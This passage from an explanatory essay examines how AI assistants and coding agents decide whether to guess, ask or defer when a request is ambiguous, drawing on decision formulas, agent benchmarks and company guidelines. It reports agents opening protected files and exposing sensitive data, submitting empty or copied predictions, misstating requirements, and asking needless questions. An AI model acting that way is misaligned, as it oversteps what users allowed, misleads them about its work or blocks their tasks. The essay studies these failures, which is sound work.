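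Vague wording can be the right hedge when people want to leave a term open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that forcing policymakers to state one explicit objective can break up a coalition whose members support a policy for different reasons. If those members ask a chatbot to draft a statement they can all sign, a vague phrase that each side can accept may be what they need. Such a phrase doesn't help the user with the jeans and blazer, because she has to decide what to wear.

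## A coding agent given incomplete instructions

If a chatbot misreads the outfit question, the user gets one bad reply and can correct it in the next message. A *coding agent* is a language model that works on a software project over many steps. It reads and edits files, runs programs and responds to the results, sometimes for hours without supervision. If it misreads the request at the start, much of what it builds afterward may depend on the mistake.

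### Guesses that later work depends on

A wrong guess does more damage when more of the program depends on it. A missing detail usually affects one small change when an agent is repairing an existing program, but *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that when an agent builds a program from scratch, a missing requirement can affect the program's overall structure, the interfaces that other programs use, the outside software it relies on and how people test it.

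The agent is also more likely to get something wrong when it has to make more guesses. If a request leaves four independent choices open and the agent guesses each one correctly 80% of the time, it gets all four right only 41% of the time. Its own tests do little to catch a wrong guess, because it writes them to fit its interpretation of the request.

Some steps are also hard to reverse. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on 69 families of tasks that involved running live computer systems. The tasks varied in how clearly the instructions stated the intention and the target, and in how much a mistake could affect. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. Signs that an action could have wide effects made little difference to their behavior.

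### Two ways to delete an account

The owner of an online shop tells a coding agent, "Let customers delete their accounts." She may want erasure, which removes everything about the customer the same day, or closure, which removes the account from the site but lets the customer reopen it years later and find their old orders. These goals are incompatible because the shop can't recover data it has erased.

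| Deliverable | If she wants erasure | If she wants closure |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to erasure: deletes the customer's details and orders | Works | Fails, because customers can't return |
| Commits to closure: hides the account, keeps the data and adds a "reopen" button | Fails, because the data remain | Works |
| Blends the two: deletes the email address and password, keeps the home address and orders, and adds a "reopen" button | Fails, because personal data remain | Fails, because customers can't log in to reopen the account |

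The blended version may run without errors, but it is a dominated action because, whichever goal the user has, choosing between the two single-goal versions by coin toss would give a better result on average.

The agent could also build both versions completely, with a setting that selects one. This resembles a chatbot's labeled list and works under either goal once the owner chooses, but it means more code to write, test and maintain. Sometimes covering both readings takes almost no extra work. In an example from *PRACTIQ* (2024), a dataset of database questions, a user asks for the maximum capacity of all stadiums, which could mean seats or standing room. The query can return both columns.

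If the agent has to choose one design and put it into use, it should consider which mistake would be harder to undo. Suppose the right design is worth 10. Closing accounts when the owner wanted erasure scores −2, because someone can still erase the data later. Erasing them when she wanted closure scores −50, because the orders are gone. If she wants erasure with probability p, the expected scores are

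erasure: 10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

closure: 10(1 − p) − 2p = 10 − 12p.

Erasure is better only if p is above about 83%, so at 80% the agent should build the version the owner probably doesn't want. But until the code runs on real accounts, a wrong design wastes only the work that went into it. The agent can leave the feature switched off until she confirms the choice.

### What different gaps do

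*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of leaving out different parts of an instruction. It uses 48 tasks, such as scheduling meetings, repairing software and setting file permissions. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, context or constraints are either ambiguous or missing.

In one task, the complete instructions tell the agent to report the number of lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, they tell it to provide "a suitable summary", and when the goal is missing, they only name the file. Context includes details such as which data source to use, and constraints are what the agent must not do or open.

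The researchers ran five models in each of four *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and manage the information it receives. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if it completed the intended task and obeyed the intended constraints, whether or not the instructions mentioned them.

| Instructions | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
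|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

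On average, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0. An unclear goal often leaves visibly unfinished work, whereas an agent can break an unstated rule and still deliver exactly the file the user asked for. Agents used the most tokens when the context was unclear, about 67,000 more per run than with complete instructions, possibly because they spent longer comparing sources.

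The 0% in the last row is weak evidence about the agents' judgment. In the meeting task, the complete version forbids opening certain protected files. The version with missing constraints omits this rule and includes the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction will probably break the omitted rule. The ambiguous version is somewhat fairer because it still prohibits opening clearly secret material, but it also describes the protected files as useful for the task.

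### How much answers could recover

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so an agent that asked and then waited had failed to complete the task. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues calculated

(1 − C) · J + C · F

for each run. C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. If the agent asked, the formula replaces its result with F.

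By this estimate, answers would nearly triple success when the goal is missing but would hardly help when constraints are missing. The agents' questions addressed 37.0% of the failures that full information could have fixed when the goal was missing, compared with only 4.2% when constraints were missing. An agent can easily notice that it has no goal, but it may see no sign that a constraint is missing.

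The estimate is generous because it assumes that any question recovers all the missing information, including details the agent didn't ask about. It also leaves out rules the agent broke before asking. But it counts only the questions these agents asked, so agents that asked more often might recover more. How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Averaged over the same five models, they asked questions in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the others.

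Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, directly measured the effect of answering an agent's questions. They adapted 100 software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agent questioned a simulated client and then built the software alone. The table shows how often two models' software passed every test.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | All requirements given at the start |
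|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that could ask questions, passing 67% of the tasks. Because the agents had instructions to clarify important details, the experiment shows how well they ask when told to, but it doesn't test whether they would notice the need themselves. Even after getting answers, the agents gave wrong accounts of 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model.

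### Obstacles found during the work

An agent can't ask at the start about a problem that only appears later. For example, it may learn halfway through a task that a database has seven similar rating columns and that nothing shows which one the user means. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask about such obstacles. It puts three to five obstacles in each of 300 software and database tasks. Of the obstacles, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

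The agent could ask a simulated human questions at any time. The human answered questions that addressed one of the obstacles and replied "irrelevant question" to the rest. Most obstacles required some exploration to discover. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions addressed 61% of the obstacles when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called *Ask-F1*. *Precision* is the share of questions that address an obstacle, and *recall* is the share of obstacles that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

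Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an agent faces five obstacles and asks 50 questions, but only four are useful, each resolving a different obstacle. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that resolves the same four obstacles with five questions has an Ask-F1 of 80%.

With all the information, four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts, but only 5–39% when they had to decide what to ask. On software tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. These drops look larger than the gaps in asking because one unresolved obstacle is enough to fail a task. An agent that independently resolves each obstacle with probability 60% will resolve all four in a task only 13% of the time.

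The researchers describe three patterns of failure. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four obstacles. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognized that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad, and only 36% addressed an obstacle.

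Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed an obstacle and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of obstacles it had asked about. Training improved precision, recall and the share of tasks solved. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa. They tested this on only 30 new tasks of each kind.

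This reward favors asking even when a question will probably miss. In a task with four obstacles, a question that addresses a new one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end. If it does so with probability p, it is worth asking when

0.55p > 0.1(1 − p),

or when p is above about 15%. Developers whose users dislike interruptions would need a larger penalty.

Newer models do much better. By December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% of tasks solved and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so the two sets of results may not be strictly comparable. Even so, the best models now solve about as many of these tasks as the earlier ones did when given all the information.

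### Requirements the user doesn't know about

In both of these tests, someone could answer every well-aimed question, but users often don't know everything their task requires. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. Asking the owner whether to retry wouldn't help, because the owner hasn't noticed this risk.

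The benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. The agent can discover all five from the project's code and records or by running experiments. The user's first instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none.

The researchers tested eight leading models with the full list of requirements and with the partial instruction. The models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of the tasks with the full list, but in 3% to 28% with the partial instruction. Each model's rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. The strict scoring accounts for part of this drop, since the share of individual requirements met fell by only 23 to 43 points.

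Part of the problem was how literally the agents took the instruction. In the partial condition, the researchers told the agents to treat the instruction as evidence of what the task needed and to inspect the project. When they told the agents to treat it as the complete specification instead, the share of requirements the agents met on the first attempt was 16 to 34 percentage points lower. Asking three of the models to plan first didn't raise the number of fully successful tasks, because the models often stopped exploring too early.

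After a failed attempt, the simulated user described a visible consequence, such as a customer paying twice, and the agent could try again up to three times. This helped, but the models still met all the requirements in only 23% to 63% of tasks. They often fixed the reported case but missed the general rule behind it.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failures, including some by weaker models, and attributed 72 to poor use of evidence. In 25 cases, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but did not fix the problem. Research tasks were harder than software tasks, possibly because a software error often shows up when the program runs, while a badly designed study can run without any error.

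### Investigating before asking

Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

An agent can therefore often learn what it needs without interrupting anyone. In the account example, it could look for a privacy notice that promises erasure or an email that invites former customers to come back. If it finds neither, it has to ask the owner, but it can use what it has read to ask a better question. It might tell her that erasing customers would also remove their orders from last year's sales figures, which she may not have considered.

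Investigation has limits too. Trinh and colleagues chose obstacles that searching could not resolve, while Liu and colleagues put every answer in the project. Real projects contain both kinds of gap, so an agent has to judge when further searching is pointless.

An agent can also break a rule by searching for the missing information. Many of the violations Huang and colleagues recorded came from opening protected files. For GLM-5.3 in one harness, 55% of runs with ambiguous constraints exposed sensitive data, compared with fewer than 1% of runs with complete instructions. An agent should therefore ask for permission before opening material that may be off limits, even if the answer might be there.

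Other gaps remain after the agent has searched and asked. If the shop's owner hasn't decided whether former customers should be able to return, the agent can explain the consequences of each design, but she still has to choose.

### The search for blended deliverables

These benchmarks mostly measure whether agents guess, ask questions or miss evidence. None reports how often agents produce a blended result, such as code that half-supports two designs. Trinh and colleagues write that agents facing unclear specifications "do not error, hedge, or escalate" but fill the gaps with confident assumptions.

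The closest evidence comes from *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026), which gave five agents 51 tasks that involved predicting a "value" from a table. Two columns fitted that description equally well, and the researchers had chosen one as the intended target. The agents predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks, which isn't surprising, since choosing at random would be wrong half the time. The more serious failure is that the agents hardly ever told the user in their final answers that another reading was possible.

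In one of these tasks, about rental bike demand, an agent invented a composite target that nothing in the request supported. This looks like a blend, but it is only one example.

In another 61 tasks, the researchers concealed how they would score the predictions. Depending on the model, 8% to 49% of submissions involved no real attempt at prediction, such as a copy of a sample file or the same answer for every case. Like a vague reply from a chatbot, such a submission can be scored under any rule but does well under none. Uncertainty about the rule doesn't seem to be the main cause, though. When the models could ask about the scoring, GPT-5.4 Nano's rate of such submissions fell only from 49% to 46%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 33%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, and its rate fell from 21% to 5%.

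Huang and colleagues found a possible sign of blending in GLM-5.3's actions in one harness. When the goal was ambiguous, 73% of its runs used a tool meant for a different goal, compared with 5% when the instructions were complete. However, the agent may only have been exploring, and 17 of the 59 runs that used such a tool still completed the intended task.

Evidence of models silently committing to one reading is much easier to find. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) examined ambiguous database questions where the models could answer each reading when asked about it separately. The models gave all the readings in only 12% to 28% of these cases. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), two coding agents received the same instruction about the range of signal strengths to use, "SNR in [7,50]". They interpreted it differently, and neither mentioned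 the ambiguity.

None of this shows that blended deliverables are rare. Most of these benchmarks check the result against one intended reading, so a blend fails just as a complete, working version of the other reading does. An agent that delivered the half-erased accounts to an owner who wanted erasure would get the same failing grade as one that had built closure properly.

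## When to commit, ask or defer

Coding agents often commit to one reading of a request without telling the user. Even if the guess is wrong, guessing may have been reasonable, depending on how likely the guess was to be right, how much harm an error would do and how much trouble a question would have caused.

### A rule for two goals

The manager wrote, "Shorten this for Thursday's meeting." The assistant assigns probability p to her wanting a one-page handout and 1 − p to her wanting the full record. Delivering the right version scores 1, and the wrong one scores −L.

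| Response | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Commit to the handout | p − (1 − p)L |
| Hedge with one version for both goals | h |
| Ask her, then deliver the right version | 1 − c |
| Defer to her or her deputy | d |

Here c is what the question costs her in time and interruption, and her answer is always reliable. Asking beats committing when 1 − c is greater than p − (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

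c < (1 − p)(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by how much worse that outcome is than success. The table below uses p = 0.8 and d = 0.5.

| Situation | L | c | Commit | Hedge | Ask | Defer | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She will see a draft, and a question is easy to answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Ask |
| She will see a draft, but she is busy | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Commit |
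| The assistant will email the report to the board | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Ask |
| The same, but she is away | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Defer |
| The same, but she is busy and a better compromise exists | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Hedge |

The hedge in the first four rows is the ten-page version, which is never the best choice. When L is 0, it is a dominated action, because a coin toss between the two proper versions averages 0.5 under either goal. When L is 4, the coin toss averages −1.5 and is no longer better than the hedge, but asking or deferring is. In the last row, the hedge is a four-page version with the main figures, which gives her three quarters of what she wanted under either goal. The 0.25 she loses is less than the 0.3 she would lose if asked a question.

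Before subtracting its cost, a question is worth the expected regret of acting without it:

1 − max[p − (1 − p)L, h, d].

With the ten-page hedge, asking a question is worth 0.2 when L is 0 and 0.5 when L is 4. If the assistant couldn't defer, asking would be worth 0.7 when L is 4, so a question is worth less when the assistant has a good alternative.

The rule also implies that committing is better than asking when the assistant's confidence, p, is above 1 − c/(1 + L). For a question with c = 0.1, that threshold is 90% when L is 0 and 98% when L is 4.

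### Wrong probabilities and wrong answers

The calculation assumes that the assistant's probabilities are accurate. Suppose L is 4, c is 0.3 and the assistant is 98% sure the user wants the handout, but only 80% of people who write such messages do. It commits, expecting to score 0.9, but averages 0, when asking would have scored 0.7. If it is instead 80% sure when the true figure is 98%, it asks and scores 0.7, when committing would have averaged 0.9. When wrong guesses carry a large penalty, overconfidence therefore lowers the score much more than excessive doubt does.

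Users also misread questions or answer carelessly. If the manager's answer is right only 90% of the time, an assistant that always follows it scores 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is worse than deferring. It can do better by combining her answer with what it already believed. If she answers "handout", the probability of the handout rises from 80% to 97%, and the assistant can commit. If she answers "full record", the probability of the full record is only 69%, so it should defer. This plan averages 0.47, slightly less than deferring from the start.

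Some questions get no useful answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) compared two kinds of questions about software problems, those a user could plausibly answer and those a user couldn't. The answerable ones tended to concern things the user could observe, such as the web address in an error message. Few users could describe the internal state of a cache manager, even if that would help the agent.

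### Users who haven't decided, and requests from several people

A question can't reveal a goal the user doesn't have yet. If the manager hasn't decided, the assistant could prepare both versions and let her choose. If making and reading the second version lowers the score by k, preparing both scores 1 − k and beats asking when k is less than c. Unlike the ten-page hedge, this gives her two finished documents. A second shortened report may take very little effort, but a second complete version of a shop's account system could take more effort than several questions.

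An 80% probability may also describe how a group is split instead of what one person is likely to want. Suppose ten people will attend the meeting, and eight want the handout while two want the full record. Asking the manager reveals what she wants, but whichever version she picks won't suit some of the others. Asking all ten takes about ten times as much effort and still leaves the disagreement. Nobody has to compromise if each person can receive a separate version, but if everyone must use the same document, someone with authority over the meeting has to choose it.

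Sometimes the order of authority is already set. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules above instructions from an application's developer, and the developer's instructions above those from users. When a developer's instruction conflicts with a user's, the model can follow this order without asking which should prevail.

### Committing so that the user can correct it

The rule so far treats a wrong commitment as final. An assistant can often reduce the damage by stating its assumption, for example, "I've assumed you want a one-page handout." Let r be the probability that the user notices a wrong assumption in time, and k the cost of redoing the work. Committing with a stated assumption then scores

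p + (1 − p)[r(1 − k) − (1 − r)L].

With p = 0.8, L = 4, k = 0.3 and r = 0.9, this is about 0.85, which is better than the 0.7 from asking when c = 0.3. If she would notice only half the time (r = 0.5), it falls to 0.47 and asking is better. The two are equal when r is about 0.74.

The statement therefore has to reach her before the harm occurs. A note at the top of a draft does, but a note at the end of a long report on work the agent has already put into use may reach her too late. If the assistant has already emailed the board, r is effectively zero for anything she can't take back.

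An assistant can also begin with reversible work that both goals require, much as the robot arm moved toward both objects before it knew which one the user wanted. In the audit report, it can identify the repetitions and the main figures while waiting for her reply. Asking then causes less delay because the work continues.

### Estimating whether a question will help

To apply the rule, an assistant needs an estimate of p. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that a language model can be uncertain about what the user means or about the answer. A clarifying question helps only with the first kind of uncertainty.

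Their method, Intent-Sim, tries to measure that uncertainty separately. The model writes a clarifying question and then generates ten replies that a user might give. Another model groups replies with the same meaning, and the software calculates the *entropy* of the groups,

−Σ q · log q,

where q is the share of replies in each group. Entropy is zero if all the replies agree and grows as they spread out.

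For example, a user might ask how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. In 80% of the simulated replies, the user means awards she won, and in 20% the user means nominations, so the entropy is 0.50. For a sentence about a "trunk", the replies split 60% to 40% between part of a car and a storage chest, so the entropy is 0.67. The assistant would ask about the trunk first because its entropy is higher.

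Zhang and Choi let each system ask about only a fixed share of requests. When GPT-3 answered trivia questions, asking about the 30% with the highest scores recovered 49% of the improvement from asking about all of them, compared with 30% for choosing at random. Results elsewhere were weaker. Intent-Sim ranked a request that would benefit from a question above one that wouldn't in 50% to 63% of comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. These tests used GPT-3 and Llama 2, so the numbers don't describe current models.

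They also found that the benefit of asking depended on how common each reading was. Clarification raised GPT-3's trivia accuracy by 18 percentage points when every reading counted equally, but by 10 when each counted in proportion to how often people in a sample had meant it. A test that gives rare readings too much weight therefore overstates the benefit of asking.

Entropy also leaves out L. An 80–20 split has the same entropy whether a mistake wastes a draft or sends the wrong document to the board, so a system that uses entropy to decide when to ask has to lower its threshold when a mistake would do more harm.

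### Calibrated prediction sets

Another approach, *conformal prediction*, uses past cases to correct a model's probabilities. The system keeps a set of options that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, rather than choosing a single option.

Suppose a developer has 19 past requests and knows what each user meant. For each request, the developer records the probability the model gave the correct reading, then uses the second-lowest as a threshold. For a new request, the system keeps every reading with at least that probability. If the new request comes from the same mix as the old ones, its correct reading is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 probabilities. The system drops the correct reading only if it ranks lowest or second-lowest, which has a 2 in 20 (10%) chance of happening.

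If the threshold is 15%, an 80–20 split leaves two readings in the set and a 90–10 split leaves one. This works even if the model's percentages are inaccurate. An overconfident model will have given low probabilities to some correct readings in the past, which lowers the threshold and produces larger sets.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to robots. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes several next steps as multiple-choice options and assigns each a probability. The robot acts if only one option remains after calibration and asks a person if more than one remains. For example, a robot told to put a bowl in the microwave may find a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. If both options remain, it asks which bowl to use. A later method, *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024), has the model first reason about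 the request using similar past examples, so that fewer unnecessary options remain after calibration.

The 90% figure is an average over requests, so the method may fail far more often on an unusual kind of request. The figure also no longer holds if users start asking for different things. A designer still has to choose the percentage with the stakes in mind. When L is 4, a robot that goes wrong 10% of the time scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 before any penalty for its questions, the same as deferring every decision in the example above.

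### Training models to ask

Developers can also train a model to decide when to ask, without calculating a probability for each goal. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li et al., September 2026) introduces *CIGAsk*, which uses one reward for asking useful questions and another for asking at the right time.

The reward for useful questions compares how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply:

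log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The software caps the gain at 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, for a reward of about 0.42. The probabilities come from a copy of the model that doesn't change during training. When the researchers took them from the model being trained instead, it asked a clarifying question for only 23% of ambiguous requests, and its answers were much less accurate.

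The reward for timing adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 if the model fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. It adds nothing if the model answers a clear request directly. Under this reward alone, asking gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance that the request is ambiguous is above one third.

Li and colleagues tested a model with seven billion parameters on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The accuracy score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

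| Rewards used in training, besides accuracy | Accuracy score | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful questions and timing | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Timing only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Useful questions only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Rewarding the model for useful questions changed what it asked. One user wanted a company's operating loss carryforward from a table covering 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for "more context", and when the user repeated the request, it gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure.

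Even the fully trained model asked many unnecessary questions. Only about 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, roughly three out of five requests it asked about would be clear. It asked less often on general trivia, about 6% to 9% of the time. The researchers used small models, English text and a simulated user who cooperated and knew the answer. Training also required labels showing which requests were ambiguous.

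Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a module called CLARITI to ask users questions on a coding agent's behalf before it starts work. They first removed details from software problems and measured which omissions most reduced success. Removing error messages was most strongly associated with failure, although the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking. They then rewarded CLARITI for asking about important details from the original descriptions, assuming that a user could supply them. The agent solved 36.8% of the problems with CLARITI's questions, about the same as with GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per problem, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

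### How late an answer still helps

During a long task, the value of an answer falls as the agent does more work that depends on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as

V(t) ≤ V(0) · [1 − C(t)],

where V(t) is the value of an answer at time t and C(t) is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information. If half the work depends on it and the agent can't undo that work, an answer can recover at most half of its original value.

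To measure the effect, they removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at fixed points, as if the user had just remembered to mention it. They set these points as percentages of the number of actions the agent needed with full instructions. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on MCP-Atlas, which tests software tool use, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair.

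| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input data, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input data, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
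| Constraints, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early almost fully restored success, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through a task. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came at the first or second action. Gulati and colleagues recommend checking the goal within the first few actions and asking about input data in the first half of the task.

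They also conclude that an answer in the second half is worse than none, but their results only partly support this. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, input data and constraints all beat no answer, so an agent that discovers late in a code repair that it has misunderstood the goal should still ask. The numbers are also noisy. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, and agents did better when they received input data 10% of the way through than at the start. On a third benchmark, of office work, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and the timing of the goal made no clear difference.

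In another 300 sessions on that office benchmark, the agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude asked its first 50% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value by that point. All three models are old as of late 2026.

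An agent can still investigate briefly before its first question, provided it doesn't build anything on a guess in the meantime.

### The case against frequent questions

Many ambiguous requests, like the question about the ten-dollar bill, have one reading that most people probably intend. An assistant that asks whenever it is 80% sure interrupts the user five times for each wrong guess it prevents, and one that asks whenever it is 98% sure interrupts her fifty times.

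Each new question may also be more annoying than the last. Suppose a task has five independent gaps, the assistant has an 80% chance of guessing each one correctly, and L is 0. Each answer is then worth 0.2. If asking the first question subtracts 0.1, the second 0.2 and the third 0.3, the assistant gains from the first, breaks even on the second and should guess the rest. If a wrong guess about one gap would do lasting harm, the assistant should ask about that one.

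Asking more questions doesn't reliably improve an agent's work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that performance often leveled off or fell as the number of questions rose, perhaps because irrelevant answers distracted the agent. GPT-5.2 asked questions far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of the office sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the extra questions did harm. In Li and colleagues' tests, an untrained model scored 0.177 for accuracy when it had to ask a question before every answer, compared with 0.312 when it answered directly.

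Experienced users often seem to prefer correcting an agent to approving its steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A *turn* is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

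Claude Code itself stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company, gives the rates for the most complex tasks as 16.4% of turns for Claude's questions and 7.1% for human interruptions. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for its stops:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
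| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in eight was for an unclear request. The choices between approaches may include cases where the user hadn't decided, or where either approach would have been fine and the agent could have picked one. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The figures also don't show how often Claude should have asked but didn't. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and an earlier question might have prevented some of these.

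The objection is strongest when mistakes are easy to fix and users can see them. Most agent actions seem to be of this kind. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. But the average is a poor guide to the risk of a particular step. If the shop owner's agent is about to erase customers' orders, it should still ask first, even if its previous 99 steps were harmless.

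### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules also depend on the stakes, though neither company gives a numerical threshold. OpenAI's October 2025 guidelines include the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI wants the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask questions where appropriate.

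OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two principles that the company added for agents in September 2025. An agent should act within a scope that the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, as a consultant does under a contract. It should also prefer reversible steps, and minimize and disclose irreversible ones. An agent that follows these principles lowers L before it has to decide whether to ask.

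*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines, the lowest level of OpenAI's hierarchy. A user can override a guideline implicitly. Someone who writes "just give me your best guess" has in effect raised c, and the model can stop asking about minor details.

OpenAI revised the document again on October 29, 2026. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new version has five central values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. It clarifies how the model should understand what people intend and use judgment in unfamiliar situations. It also revises the guidance on side effects and changes some default behaviors, so some details of the 2025 wording may no longer apply.

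Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more openly on judgment. It tells the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and Anthropic reports training Claude to do so. Askell and colleagues concede that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than fixed rules. They think clear rules make the most sense when errors are severe, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. By that standard, a company could reasonably require an agent to ask for confirmation before every deletion of customer records but let it decide how long a draft should be.

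## How to test for compromises that serve no one

Developers still need to test whether a model follows its rules about when to ask and when to commit to one goal, and whether it ever blends goals into a result no user wants. Most benchmarks for coding agents can't detect such blends because they grade each response against one intended goal. A better test uses requests that could have either of two known goals and scores each response under both.

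### Writing the requests

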